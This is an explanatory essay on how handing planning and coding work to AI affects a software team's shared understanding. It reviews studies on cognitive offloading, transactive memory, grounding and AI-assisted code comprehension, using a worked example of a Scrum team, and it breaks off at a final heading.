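# Cognitive offloading to AI in teams and its effect on shared understanding

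## What is cognitive offloading, and what does a team need to understand in common?

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an external tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. A shopper who writes a list does not have to remember twelve items, and an accountant with a calculator does not have to add up the columns herself. The usual definition comes from the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, who defined it in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) as physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding by changing what information a person has to process.

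Cognitive offloading doesn't require a device. Somebody who tilts her head to look at a rotated picture is offloading, because the tilt saves her from rotating the picture in her mind. So is somebody who sets a phone reminder for an appointment. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how people keep track of things they mean to do later, and the aids it lists include diaries, sticky notes and other people. A developer who asks a colleague to remind her about a deadline is offloading the task of remembering it to him.

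The definition concerns one person and one task. In a team, the mental work that one member offloads may be work that another member was relying on, or work that several members used to do together.

### A team of six with two weeks to plan

Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, studied six-person software teams that used Scrum, a common method in which a team plans and finishes its work in short fixed periods called sprints. Their sprints lasted two weeks. Each team had a product owner, who speaks for the client and decides what matters most; a Scrum Master, who runs the meetings and clears obstacles; and four developers.

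Suppose the client is an online bookshop that wants its customers to be able to pay through a new payment provider by the end of the sprint. One developer builds the pages customers see, another writes the server code, a third connects that code to the payment provider, and the fourth tests the result.

Before they start, the six need to make a backlog, which is a list of tasks. They estimate each task in story points, a rough unit of effort, and forecast their velocity, the number of points they can finish in one sprint. They also put the tasks in order and ask what could go wrong. Caraeni and colleagues list all five jobs as work that a team can give to an AI system.

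### Storage, computation and judgment

When the team keeps its backlog on an electronic board, it hands over storage. The board returns what somebody put there.

The velocity forecast is mostly computation. If the team finished 38, 42 and 40 points in its last three sprints, the average is 40. Four developers with ten working days each make 40 developer-days. If one developer is away for three days, 37 developer-days remain, and the forecast drops to 37 points. A spreadsheet can do this, and any member can check it, because the team chose the numbers and the rule.

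When the bookshop writes that customers should be able to "pay as usual", somebody has to judge what that includes. It might cover saved cards, gift vouchers, or refunds. Neither the email nor a calculation can settle this, so whoever interprets the request has to draw on what they know about this client and this shop, and may have to call and ask.

Earlier tools mostly took over storage and computation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), older tools left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, can do the composing too. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, list synthesis, reasoning, planning and decision making among the tasks people now offload. Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that offloading was starting to reach "the things we thought were cognitively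 ours".

A single AI system can also restate a problem, propose solutions, supply the standards for choosing among them and help check the result. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) treats this combination as the new condition that generative AI introduces. The accountant with a calculator still had to decide which columns to add, but a chatbot could, in one conversation, tell the bookshop team what "pay as usual" means, write the tasks, define when each task is finished and review its own list against that definition.

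Most planning jobs mix the three kinds of work, so a job's name is a poor guide to which kinds a team offloads when it gives the job to AI.

| Planning job | Storage and computation | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Keeping the list and giving every entry the same format | Deciding what "pay as usual" includes |
| Estimates | Looking up how long similar tasks took | Deciding whether the new provider resembles the old one |
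| Velocity forecast | Averaging past sprints and correcting for absences | Deciding whether those sprints are a fair guide to this one |
| Order of tasks | Sorting the tasks once the team knows which depend on which | Noticing that refunds depend on a contract the bookshop has not signed |
| Risks | Keeping a record of problems from earlier projects | Working out what could go wrong with this client and this code |

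Delegation is offloading in which the tool produces the judgment, plan or text. A team delegates when it gives an AI system the client's email and asks it to write the backlog. Using software to sort an existing backlog by date is offloading but not delegation.

Some writers define delegation more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, defines it to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The bookshop team can delegate in the narrow sense without transferring any of these. If a chatbot drafts the plan and the payment page fails, the bookshop will still hold the product owner responsible.

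The AI's output to a team also differs in kind from a stored fact. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish offloading information, such as a phone number, from offloading a belief, which goes on to guide what a person does. In the full case they describe, AI output helps cause the belief, the person acts on it, and it continues to influence their later decisions. For example, a team that believes "the payment link is the risky part of this sprint" will focus on the payment link and check everything else less carefully.

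People can delegate a judgment to an AI without accepting its answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The six could instead ask for a list of risks and spend half an hour critiquing it.

### What each member has to know

On the second Monday of the sprint, the payment provider's test system stops working. The developer on the payment link knows that the tester plans to start testing payments on Wednesday, that the page developer only needs to see the format of the provider's replies, and that the bookshop cares far more about cards than vouchers. So she writes a small stand-in program that returns made-up replies, and she leaves the vouchers for later. The others can work with the stand-in, and nobody has to call a meeting.

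Without any one of those facts, she would have had to stop and ask, or guess.

A mental model is a person's understanding of a system, which they use to describe it, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, trace the idea's use in research on teams to an observation that expert teams can often coordinate "without the need to communicate". Psychologists explained this by proposing that the members had a shared mental model, a compatible understanding of the important parts of the task and of how they would work together on it.

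In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) measured these two halves separately, one about the task and one about the team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021), a review of research on people who work with autonomous machines, divides the content further, into models of the team's equipment, of the task with its procedures and constraints, of members' strengths and weaknesses, and of the roles and dependencies between members. The bookshop developer used all four that Monday. She knew what a stand-in could imitate, what the client wanted most, what her colleagues could do with made-up data and who was waiting for her.

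Her colleagues need other things if they are to act without asking:

- The product owner must know which tasks hold up others. Otherwise she may agree to a change on the phone that costs the team three days.
- The Scrum Master needs to know who is waiting for whom, though he can do without the details of the code.
- For the page developer, the important thing is what the provider sends back when it refuses a card, and what the shop wants the customer to see then.
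- The server developer has to know whether the shop keeps a book reserved after a failed payment.
- The tester needs the assumptions behind all of this, since those are what she is going to test.

These lists overlap but are far from identical. The word "shared" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) point out in *Measuring Team Knowledge* that people share a belief by holding it in common and share a dessert by dividing it up, and that team knowledge involves both. In their example of a surgical team, the nurse and the surgeon need some knowledge in common, and the nurse's knowledge has to fit with the surgeon's, but she does not need to understand everything he understands.

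Some theorists go further and regard complete overlap in knowledge as a fault. A team exists because the job is too large or complex for one person, and a team whose members all knew exactly the same things would lose the advantage of having several people. Cooke and colleagues also mention the danger of groupthink, in which members of a group agree too readily.

A shared model can still be wrong. All six members could wrongly believe that the provider handles refunds automatically and still coordinate smoothly. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus therefore distinguish similarity, the match between members' models, from accuracy, the match between those models and a correct one.

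### Knowing who knows, and knowing that others know

Much of what a team knows is known by only one member, and the others just need to know whom to ask. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) illustrates this with couples. During a blackout, a partner who doesn't know where the candles are can find them by asking the other. The partner who agrees to pay the bills becomes the couple's source on money. Each partner keeps a rough mental directory of what the other knows in detail.

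Transactive memory is this division of knowledge in a group and the members' knowledge of who knows what. The bookshop's tester has never read the payment provider's refund rules, but she knows that the developer working on the payment link has, which is enough for most purposes.

According to Wegner and colleagues, people build directories like hers from explicit agreement, impressions of who is better at what, and knowledge of who had access to the information. If the server developer took the client's call on Thursday, the others will go to him with questions about it. A directory can become wrong when responsibility moves without a clear handover, and then two people may do the same work, or each may leave it to the other.

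DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus distinguish the two ideas by where the knowledge lies. Research on shared mental models focuses on what members know in common, while research on transactive memory focuses on what they know separately and how they access it. The ideas overlap, since understanding the team includes some understanding of what its members know, but they can fail separately. If the developer working on the payment link falls ill, everyone may still understand the plan and know to ask that developer about refunds, but be unable to reach them.

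Common ground is what people in a conversation know, and know that the others know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and hold that all collective action depends on it. For example, two pianists starting a duet must both assume they are about to play the same piece, and they must keep adjusting to each other as they play.

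The mutual part is easy to overlook. Suppose the bookshop emails on Friday to say that vouchers can wait, and the page developer and the tester each read the message alone at home. Their pictures of the task now agree on this point, but neither knows that the other has read the email. On Monday the tester cannot tell whether the voucher box will still be on the page, so she has to ask or prepare for both cases. Once the product owner mentions the email in front of everybody, the news is common ground and they can all rely on it.

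### The plan and the planning

Teams gain much of this shared understanding while they plan. Deliberation means raising, questioning and settling assumptions, risks and choices together before acting. In the bookshop team's planning meeting, the tester might ask what happens to an order when the provider refuses a card. The server developer has assumed that the shop puts the book back on sale at once, while the page developer has assumed that the customer gets a second try. The product owner does not know and says she will ring the client.

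The written result is one more line in the backlog, "keep the book reserved for ten minutes after a failed payment". An AI system that read the client's email and the provider's manual might have written the same line sooner. The six would then have the task, and they might learn the reason for it by reading the plan carefully, as a new colleague would. Or they might build the feature without finding out that two of them understood "failed payment" differently, or that the product owner was the person to ask.

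The velocity forecast seems unlikely to cause such a loss, because the team is no less prepared for the second Monday when a spreadsheet works out the average. Caraeni and colleagues propose that there is an offloading threshold somewhere between these cases, past which delegating more of a task starts to harm the team's understanding of it. This raises the question of when delegating a task also deprives the team of understanding it will need later.

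## What does a person gain and lose by handing mental work to a tool?

The best-controlled evidence comes from people who worked alone. The older part of it is about memory, where the gain from offloading is large. In a laboratory task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, a person drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but has to remember that a few of them belong at a different edge. People typically get 50 to 60% of these special circles right when they rely on memory, and 90 to 100% when they move each one towards its edge as soon as it appears, so that its position works as a reminder.

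Ngai and Gilbert (2026) write in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* that reminders can cut memory errors tenfold or more, and they cite studies showing that external aids also help a great deal in everyday life. Forgetting to do things accounts for 50 to 70% of everyday memory failures in the diary studies that Gilbert and colleagues review. A developer who has promised to call the payment provider at three o'clock therefore has good reason to set an alarm.

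### Where the freed attention goes

The alarm also spares her from thinking about the call all afternoon. Several experiments provide evidence on whether people then think harder about something else.

Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, had twenty psychology students study pairs of word lists on a computer. Students had 20 seconds to study the first list, which had ten nouns. On half the trials, they then saved the file and could count on studying it again before the test. On the other half, they closed it without saving. They then studied a second list, counted backwards for 20 seconds, and took a test on the second list. Students recalled 43% of its words when they had saved the first list and 33% when they had not.

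With only twenty people, the data fit a true benefit of anything from 3 to 17 percentage points. In two follow-up experiments the benefit disappeared, once when saving was unreliable and once when the first list was short. Both results make sense if the benefit comes from no longer having to hold the first list in mind. A student who distrusts the file keeps rehearsing the words, and a short list takes little effort to hold. Storm gives much the same explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) extends the finding to other demanding tasks after saving.

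People also choose what to keep in their heads. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert, in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that participants preferred to set reminders for the most valuable intentions. Their memory for the less valuable ones improved too, even when only the valuable ones had reminders.

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, looked more directly at where attention goes. Their 320 students judged whether strings of letters were words. They also had to press the space bar when a word such as DUNE appeared, then type the word they had learned with it. Four times before any such word could appear, the students saw an on-screen question about what they were thinking.

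By the second session, students without reminders were thinking about the side job at roughly 40% of these moments, compared with about 15% for students who had used reminders before and were now promised them every time. About three quarters of the thoughts of students promised reminders were on the word judgments, compared with half for those without reminders. Mind-wandering was rare in both groups, at around one thought in ten.

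So the attention did go to other work, but the only other work available was judging letter strings, which is easy. A product owner whose AI system has just written the backlog could spend the next half hour on the risks of the sprint or on her email, and we can't predict which from this kind of experiment.

Dupre and Ball also withheld reminders from some students who had been told to expect one every time. These students had stopped preparing to remember, and they responded correctly to only 15% of the target words, compared with 29% for students who had never had reminders.

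### Copying without remembering

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured this loss with the Pattern Copy Task, which works as follows:

1. A tablet holds a model, a grid with 12 pictures of everyday objects such as clothing or kitchenware, and an empty grid beside it. Only one of the two is visible at a time.
2. The person opens the model and looks at it for as long as they like.
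3. They switch to the empty grid, which hides the model, and drag pictures from a supply into the positions they remember.
4. They go back to the model as often as they want until the copy is complete, and then start on the next of 20 patterns.

The number of times a person looks at the model is a measure of offloading. Someone who places all twelve pictures after one look is using memory, while someone who looks again for each picture is using the model instead.

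Grinschgl and colleagues ran three experiments with 172 students in each. In the first, students copied patterns from a model, and half of them had to wait two seconds whenever they opened it. The wait discouraged looking, and these students looked 2.3 times per pattern, while the others looked 3.6 times. The students who looked more often were faster, taking 49 seconds per pattern compared with 55 for the others, excluding the waits. Both groups made almost no errors.

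The students then had to rebuild all 20 patterns from memory in a surprise test. Those who had looked more often put an average of 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had looked less often.

In the second experiment, the researchers told half the students about the memory test in advance. These students looked at the model less often, worked more slowly and remembered more. Among students who could open the model without waiting, those who knew about the test placed 5.2 of 8 pictures correctly, compared with 4.2 for those who did not. It seemed that people had to offload less to remember the patterns, and that the capacity freed by offloading was lost.

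The third experiment complicates this. Half the students could place only one picture per look, so they had to offload as much as the task allowed.

| | Pictures placed correctly, of 12 | Seconds per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, test unexpected | 4.7 | 43 |
| Free to choose, test expected | 5.2 | 45 |
| One picture per look, test unexpected | 1.8 | 35 |
| One picture per look, test expected | 4.2 | 45 |

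Students who offloaded as much as possible and did not expect a test remembered very little. Those who offloaded just as much but knew about the test did almost as well as students who were free to choose how much to offload, though they were somewhat worse at recognising which pictures belonged to a pattern. Grinschgl and colleagues conclude that people can use the freed capacity to learn, at least under these extreme conditions.

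The last column shows that learning slowed the students down. Those who expected the test took ten seconds longer per pattern and lost their speed advantage. If this carries over to plans, a developer who reads an AI-written backlog knowing she must explain it on Monday should remember much more of it than one who only needs to file it, but she will also save less time.

### Losing the connections

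Remembering a plan means remembering both its tasks and what they depend on. Someone who forgets a task can look it up on the board, but someone who forgets that refunds depend on a contract the bookshop has not signed may not realise there is anything to look up. On the Monday when the payment provider's test system failed, the developer relied on knowing these dependencies, such as who was waiting for what.

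Two earlier studies by Lu and colleagues had suggested that such connections survive offloading. Participants who saved a list forgot many of its words but kept a sense of what the words had in common. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) tested this with a longer, less orderly list in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*. Forty students typed 48 words into a file as they appeared. The words were in random order, with six from each of eight categories, such as fruit. Half the students expected to have the file at the test, as they had in two earlier rounds, and the other half knew they would not. Neither group was given the file at the test.

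The students who had relied on the file recalled far fewer words, from fewer categories, and were less likely to recall words from the same category together. They had lost part of the list's structure as well as some of its words. A second experiment with another 40 students gave the same results.

Magen and Tomer-Offen think their results may differ from those of earlier studies because of the lists. Lu and colleagues used 10 to 15 words with a single theme that was hard to miss. A sprint backlog is more like the 48-word list, since it mixes tasks for pages, server code and payments. Still, belonging to the same category is a much simpler relation than depending on an unsigned contract, and nobody in these experiments had to understand why one item led to another. But every student had typed every word, so the experiments do show that people can write items down without learning how the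 items are related.

### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

In all these experiments the tool stored information, but an AI assistant can also do the reasoning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have such help for a few minutes and then lose it. They randomly assigned 1,222 people in the United States to work with or without AI across three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

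In the first experiment, participants solved 15 increasingly hard fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone.

Participants could also skip a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues count skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a short skill test at the start. The third used reading comprehension, with five problems in the assisted phase and three afterwards.

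| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems on their own in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

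The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could use the AI's answers to solve three. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, so more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing all participants before any of them could use the AI, so its six-point gap is the better estimate for fractions.

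Missed practice may also explain part of the gap. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and had seen the right answer after each mistake. Somebody who asks for the answers misses that practice, and would be behind even if the AI had no other effect on them. Liu and colleagues regard lost practice as the minimum conclusion from their results. They also suspect that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it did before. However, their participants received the same pay regardless of what they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying.

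People's later performance varied with how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI.

The participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. Another 37 people had access to the AI but said they had not used it. They solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had AI, although both groups had worked unaided. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, so those 37 must have differed in some way that the test missed, or have been lucky. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

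Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight after taking the AI away. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day, or what months of daily use would do.

### Understanding code that an AI wrote

Solving fractions is a general skill, whereas the bookshop team needs to understand one particular piece of software. Experiments with programmers are closer to the team's situation.

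Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that the developers who worked with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. Those who had the AI write the code for them scored lowest.

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, university staff and professional developers, each wrote one small program by hand and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted bugs in the code for all three, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know in advance that they would have to do this, and they had never seen the code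 for the third program.

| | Written by hand | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per bug found, adjusted for person and task | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The chatbot saved participants ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. But they missed more bugs, and a missed bug in a payment page can take up much more than ten minutes of a team's time. The programs were also tiny, with one short piece of code to write in each, and the search came in the same session. In a large system, a developer may return to the code weeks later, which Oertel and colleagues did not test.

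The participants had ten minutes to spare after using the chatbot and could have used some of that time to check its code, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking. Ten participants said they had looked over the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". In this study, most of the freed effort does not seem to have gone into harder work.

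Part of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may measure recall as much as understanding. Five participants thought their own programming mistakes had helped them by showing them where things could go wrong.

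The right-hand column matters most for a team. Developers who had produced the code with the chatbot took about nine seconds longer per bug than those who had written it by hand, and people new to the code took 46 seconds longer than the chatbot users. When one member of the bookshop team writes the server code, the other five are new to it whether or not an AI helped. How much they understand depends on what they read and discuss, which the experiment did not cover.

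As in the fraction experiments, how people used the tool mattered. Participants were slower to find bugs if more of their final code came straight from the chatbot, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. They were slower still if they had done both.

Other studies that Oertel and colleagues summarise point in different directions:

- Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on existing code with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They did the tasks better but understood the code no better. Those who checked the AI's work often understood more.
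- Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. They had 21 participants.
- Balepur and colleagues compared two kinds of AI. Of 54 students who built a website, those who used a coding agent, which writes and edits the files itself, did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

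Groups of 15 or 21 are too small to rule out a moderate loss, so the first two results do little to weaken the others. The third suggests the loss grows as the tool takes over more of the work. Oertel and colleagues used a chatbot, so their figures may understate the effect of agents.

The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, 2025), recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to Oertel and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays and had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also remained less engaged in the last session, when they wrote without ChatGPT, but only 18 people took part in that session. People who do less of a task would be expected to show weaker connectivity during it, so this result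 does not show that they lost any ability.

### Why people misjudge the trade

Many people use tools sensibly. In *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, Gilbert (2014) found that participants set more reminders when they had more need of them, either because they had three things to remember instead of one or because interruptions made forgetting more likely.

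People also tend to set too many reminders. To measure this, researchers let participants in the circle task choose between earning 10 points for each special circle they remember unaided and earning fewer points with a reminder. The best choice depends on how good the person's memory is. Someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders can expect 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 points per circle from memory, so she should use reminders when they are worth 6 points and refuse them when they are worth 5. Gilbert and colleagues report that people consistently choose reminders more often than would maximize their points.

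One cause of overusing reminders is lack of confidence. People often expect their memory to be worse than it is, and those who trust it less set more reminders, even when their memory is no worse. Another cause is that remembering is tiring. Ngai and Gilbert cite evidence that people choose better when money depends on it, presumably because the effort is then worth making. Scoring by points doesn't count the benefit of less effort, so some of this apparent overuse may be a reasonable preference for comfort.

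Relying on memory is also riskier than using a reminder, which almost always works. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, described the same choice in two ways. Some participants earned fewer points when they used reminders, and others lost points for using them. Those who lost points used reminders closer to the optimal amount. People tend to prefer a certain gain to a risky one, but they become more willing to take a risk when both options look like losses.

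People also misjudge how long tasks take with AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 1,237 participants and 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarising an article. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take, and the other did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

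People's predictions of how long the tasks would take them alone were accurate on average, but with AI the tasks took 58 seconds longer than they had predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones, while people had expected it to save more than a minute per task. The AI replied in about three seconds, so people spent nearly all the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers.

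Participants who used the AI found the work easier, rating their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, so when they expect a task to feel easy, they also expect it to be quick. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They compared one sample's predictions with the other sample's times, and never asked anyone how long a task had felt. Their tasks also all took under five minutes. On the longer programming tasks that Oertel and colleagues set, AI did save time.

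Judging how much understanding one has lost is even harder. Oertel and colleagues asked 33 of their participants how well they understood their handwritten code and the chatbot's code. Twelve said they understood the handwritten code better, three said the chatbot's, and 18 rated both the same, although on average the participants found fewer bugs in the chatbot's code and took longer to find them. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who gave higher ones generally found bugs faster.

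People can learn to judge their own memory better if they see how well they perform. Ngai and Gilbert had participants predict their memory score on five practice trials and then told them the actual score. Afterwards, these participants predicted more accurately and made better choices about reminders. In a second experiment, with 416 people, making predictions without being told the score did not help.

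That feedback is easy to give in a memory task, because the person tries to remember and the computer counts the correct answers. A developer who has an AI write the plan can find out whether it works, but she gets no score for how well she understands it, and she can't compare that with how well she would have understood it if she had written it herself.

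## How does working through a problem together build shared understanding?

During its planning meeting, the bookshop team happened to discover that its members disagreed about failed payments. Psychologists who study teams have tried to explain how such a conversation lets people coordinate later with little talk. They did most of this work before AI could write a team's plans.

### From an unstated assumption to coordinated work

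The server developer did not realise that his idea of a refused card was an assumption. People rarely volunteer beliefs like this unless something prompts them. In the meeting, the tester's question made him explain what his code would do, and the page developer saw that the code would not work with the page.

Once the team has heard both versions, it can find out why they differ. A payment can fail because the bank refuses the card or because the connection to the provider drops. The shop knows it hasn't been paid after a refusal, but it may not know after a dropped connection. The team might agree to replace "failed" with "refused" when the bank turns a card down and "unconfirmed" when the connection drops.

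They also learn what each of them knows and plans to do. The developer working on the payment link turns out to know the provider's error codes, and the server developer says he will write the timer that keeps a book reserved.

On the second Wednesday, the tester finds an order that shows neither a payment nor a refusal. She recognises this as an unconfirmed payment, knows that the server will hold the book for ten minutes, and sends the error code to the colleague who can read it. Psychologists call this implicit coordination, in which people anticipate what their colleagues need and adjust without discussing it.

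According to this account, talking a problem through aligns people's understanding, people with matching understanding coordinate better, and better coordination improves their work. There is much more evidence for the last two claims than for the first.

### How people establish that they have understood each other

What one colleague says becomes common ground only when the others show that they have understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and they divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for another to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it, which completes the contribution.

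A listener may not notice that someone spoke, may not catch the words, or may not understand them. When the product owner says that vouchers can wait, the page developer may hear every word and still not know whether to remove the voucher box. Asking "so I take the box out?" shows the product owner what is unclear, so she can clarify it.

People could simply assume that others have understood them unless somebody objects. According to Clark and Brennan, they usually look for positive evidence, which commonly takes one of these forms:

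- The listener keeps paying attention, for example by looking at the speaker.
- The listener acknowledges what the speaker said, with a nod or an "uh huh".
- The listener replies in a way that fits, such as by answering the question.

A speaker learns more from a fitting reply than from a nod, which is easy to give while thinking about something else. If the server developer answers "then I'll need a timer", the others can hear how he understood the plan and correct him if he is wrong.

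Nobody understands another person perfectly, so people stop checking once they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion. It is stricter when exact content matters. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener help fix it.

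Clark and Brennan mostly describe conversations between two people. *Common ground and coordination in joint activity* extends Clark's work to coordinated activity in general and treats conversation as a small-scale example. Six people in a meeting have a harder time establishing common ground, because they form 15 pairs and most pairs never check their understanding with each other. If two developers agree on what "refused" means while the other four nod, nobody has learned much about what those four understood.

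### Teams that plan well and think alike

In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*, Stout and colleagues (1999) studied teams from planning through to performance in Gunship, a simple simulation. According to Sterling and Lickteig's summary in *Command and Control Planning and Teamwork*, teams that planned better had more similar mental models, offered each other more information before anyone asked, and made fewer errors when the workload was high.

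This compares better planners with worse ones, so it does not prove that the planning made the difference. A team might plan well, think alike and make few errors because its members are capable.

Sterling and Lickteig's data have the same weakness. They followed 14 US Army command staff working in four groups through six simulated missions. The staff rated their own planning, and observers rated their teamwork. The two ratings agreed on whether a group had done relatively well or badly in 71 to 86% of cases, depending on the aspect of teamwork. But the two groups with the best teamwork ratings also had the most senior officers. One junior group rated its planning slightly higher than any other group did, although observers rated its teamwork low. Sterling and Lickteig recommend an experiment that varies how much planning teams do.

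In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student, working alone, compared concepts two at a time, and the researchers used a network algorithm to measure how closely partners' answers matched. Pairs with more similar mental models, whether of the task or of working together, went on to show better teamwork and performance. Once the researchers accounted for teamwork, similarity had no further link to performance, which is consistent with shared models helping by improving coordination. But the researchers measured similarity rather than creating it, so some other difference between the pairs could explain both the similarity and the better results.

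Results were more mixed in working teams. Mathieu and colleagues studied 43 Navy air traffic control teams and found that members of the more effective teams had more similar models of the task. Similar models of the team were not linked to effectiveness on their own, but they were when combined with similar task models.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined the results of 65 studies covering 3,738 groups and found a correlation of .38 between team cognition and performance. Team cognition, in their usage, includes shared mental models and transactive memory. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 62% of the teams in the top half for team cognition would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% by chance.

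Some of that link may come from how performance is rated. The correlation was .44 when supervisors or the teams themselves rated performance, and .31 with objective measures such as a simulation score. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected this gap, partly because raters may give a team higher scores when they see signs that its members think alike.

Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%.

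| | Correlation with teamwork behaviour | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models | .29 | .32 |
| Transactive memory, broad measures | .68 | .47 |
| Transactive memory, specialisation only | .55 | .35 |

Transactive memory appears to matter more for performance than shared models only when it is measured broadly. The broad measures include how smoothly members coordinate, so they partly measure the teamwork they are supposed to predict. Narrower measures, which cover only how members divide up roles and knowledge, correlate with performance about as strongly as shared models do.

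These averages also combine very different versions of team cognition. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), who set out to update the meta-analysis, note that it had found more than 50 terms for them. Some studies find no significant link. Chou, Lin and Chou followed 98 undergraduates and found none between transactive memory and team performance, although 98 students make up only a modest number of teams.

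### Groups that trained together

Researchers have to control which teams get shared experience to test whether it causes better teamwork. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) trained people to assemble radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three. Those who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. Each group recalled the assembly procedure and then built a radio.

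The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues used video recordings to compare several cognitive and social explanations, and concluded that training together had helped mainly by building transactive memory.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but members who trained together had also met before, so the groups differed in more than how they learned the task. The video analysis suggests that getting acquainted was not the main cause. That part of the argument is still correlational, because the researchers observed transactive memory and could not assign it. The study also tested groups on learning to build a radio, which is different from arguing over a plan.

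Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field studies consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance, but the null result from Chou and colleagues suggests the link is less consistent than that. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, tested a different kind of training. Sixteen teams of three all learned a complex task, and eight of them first took a course in skills such as problem-solving, goal setting and allocating roles. Those eight developed stronger transactive memory and performed better. With only eight teams in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the result suggests that people can learn to build transactive memory faster.

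### Would a briefing or a good document do as well?

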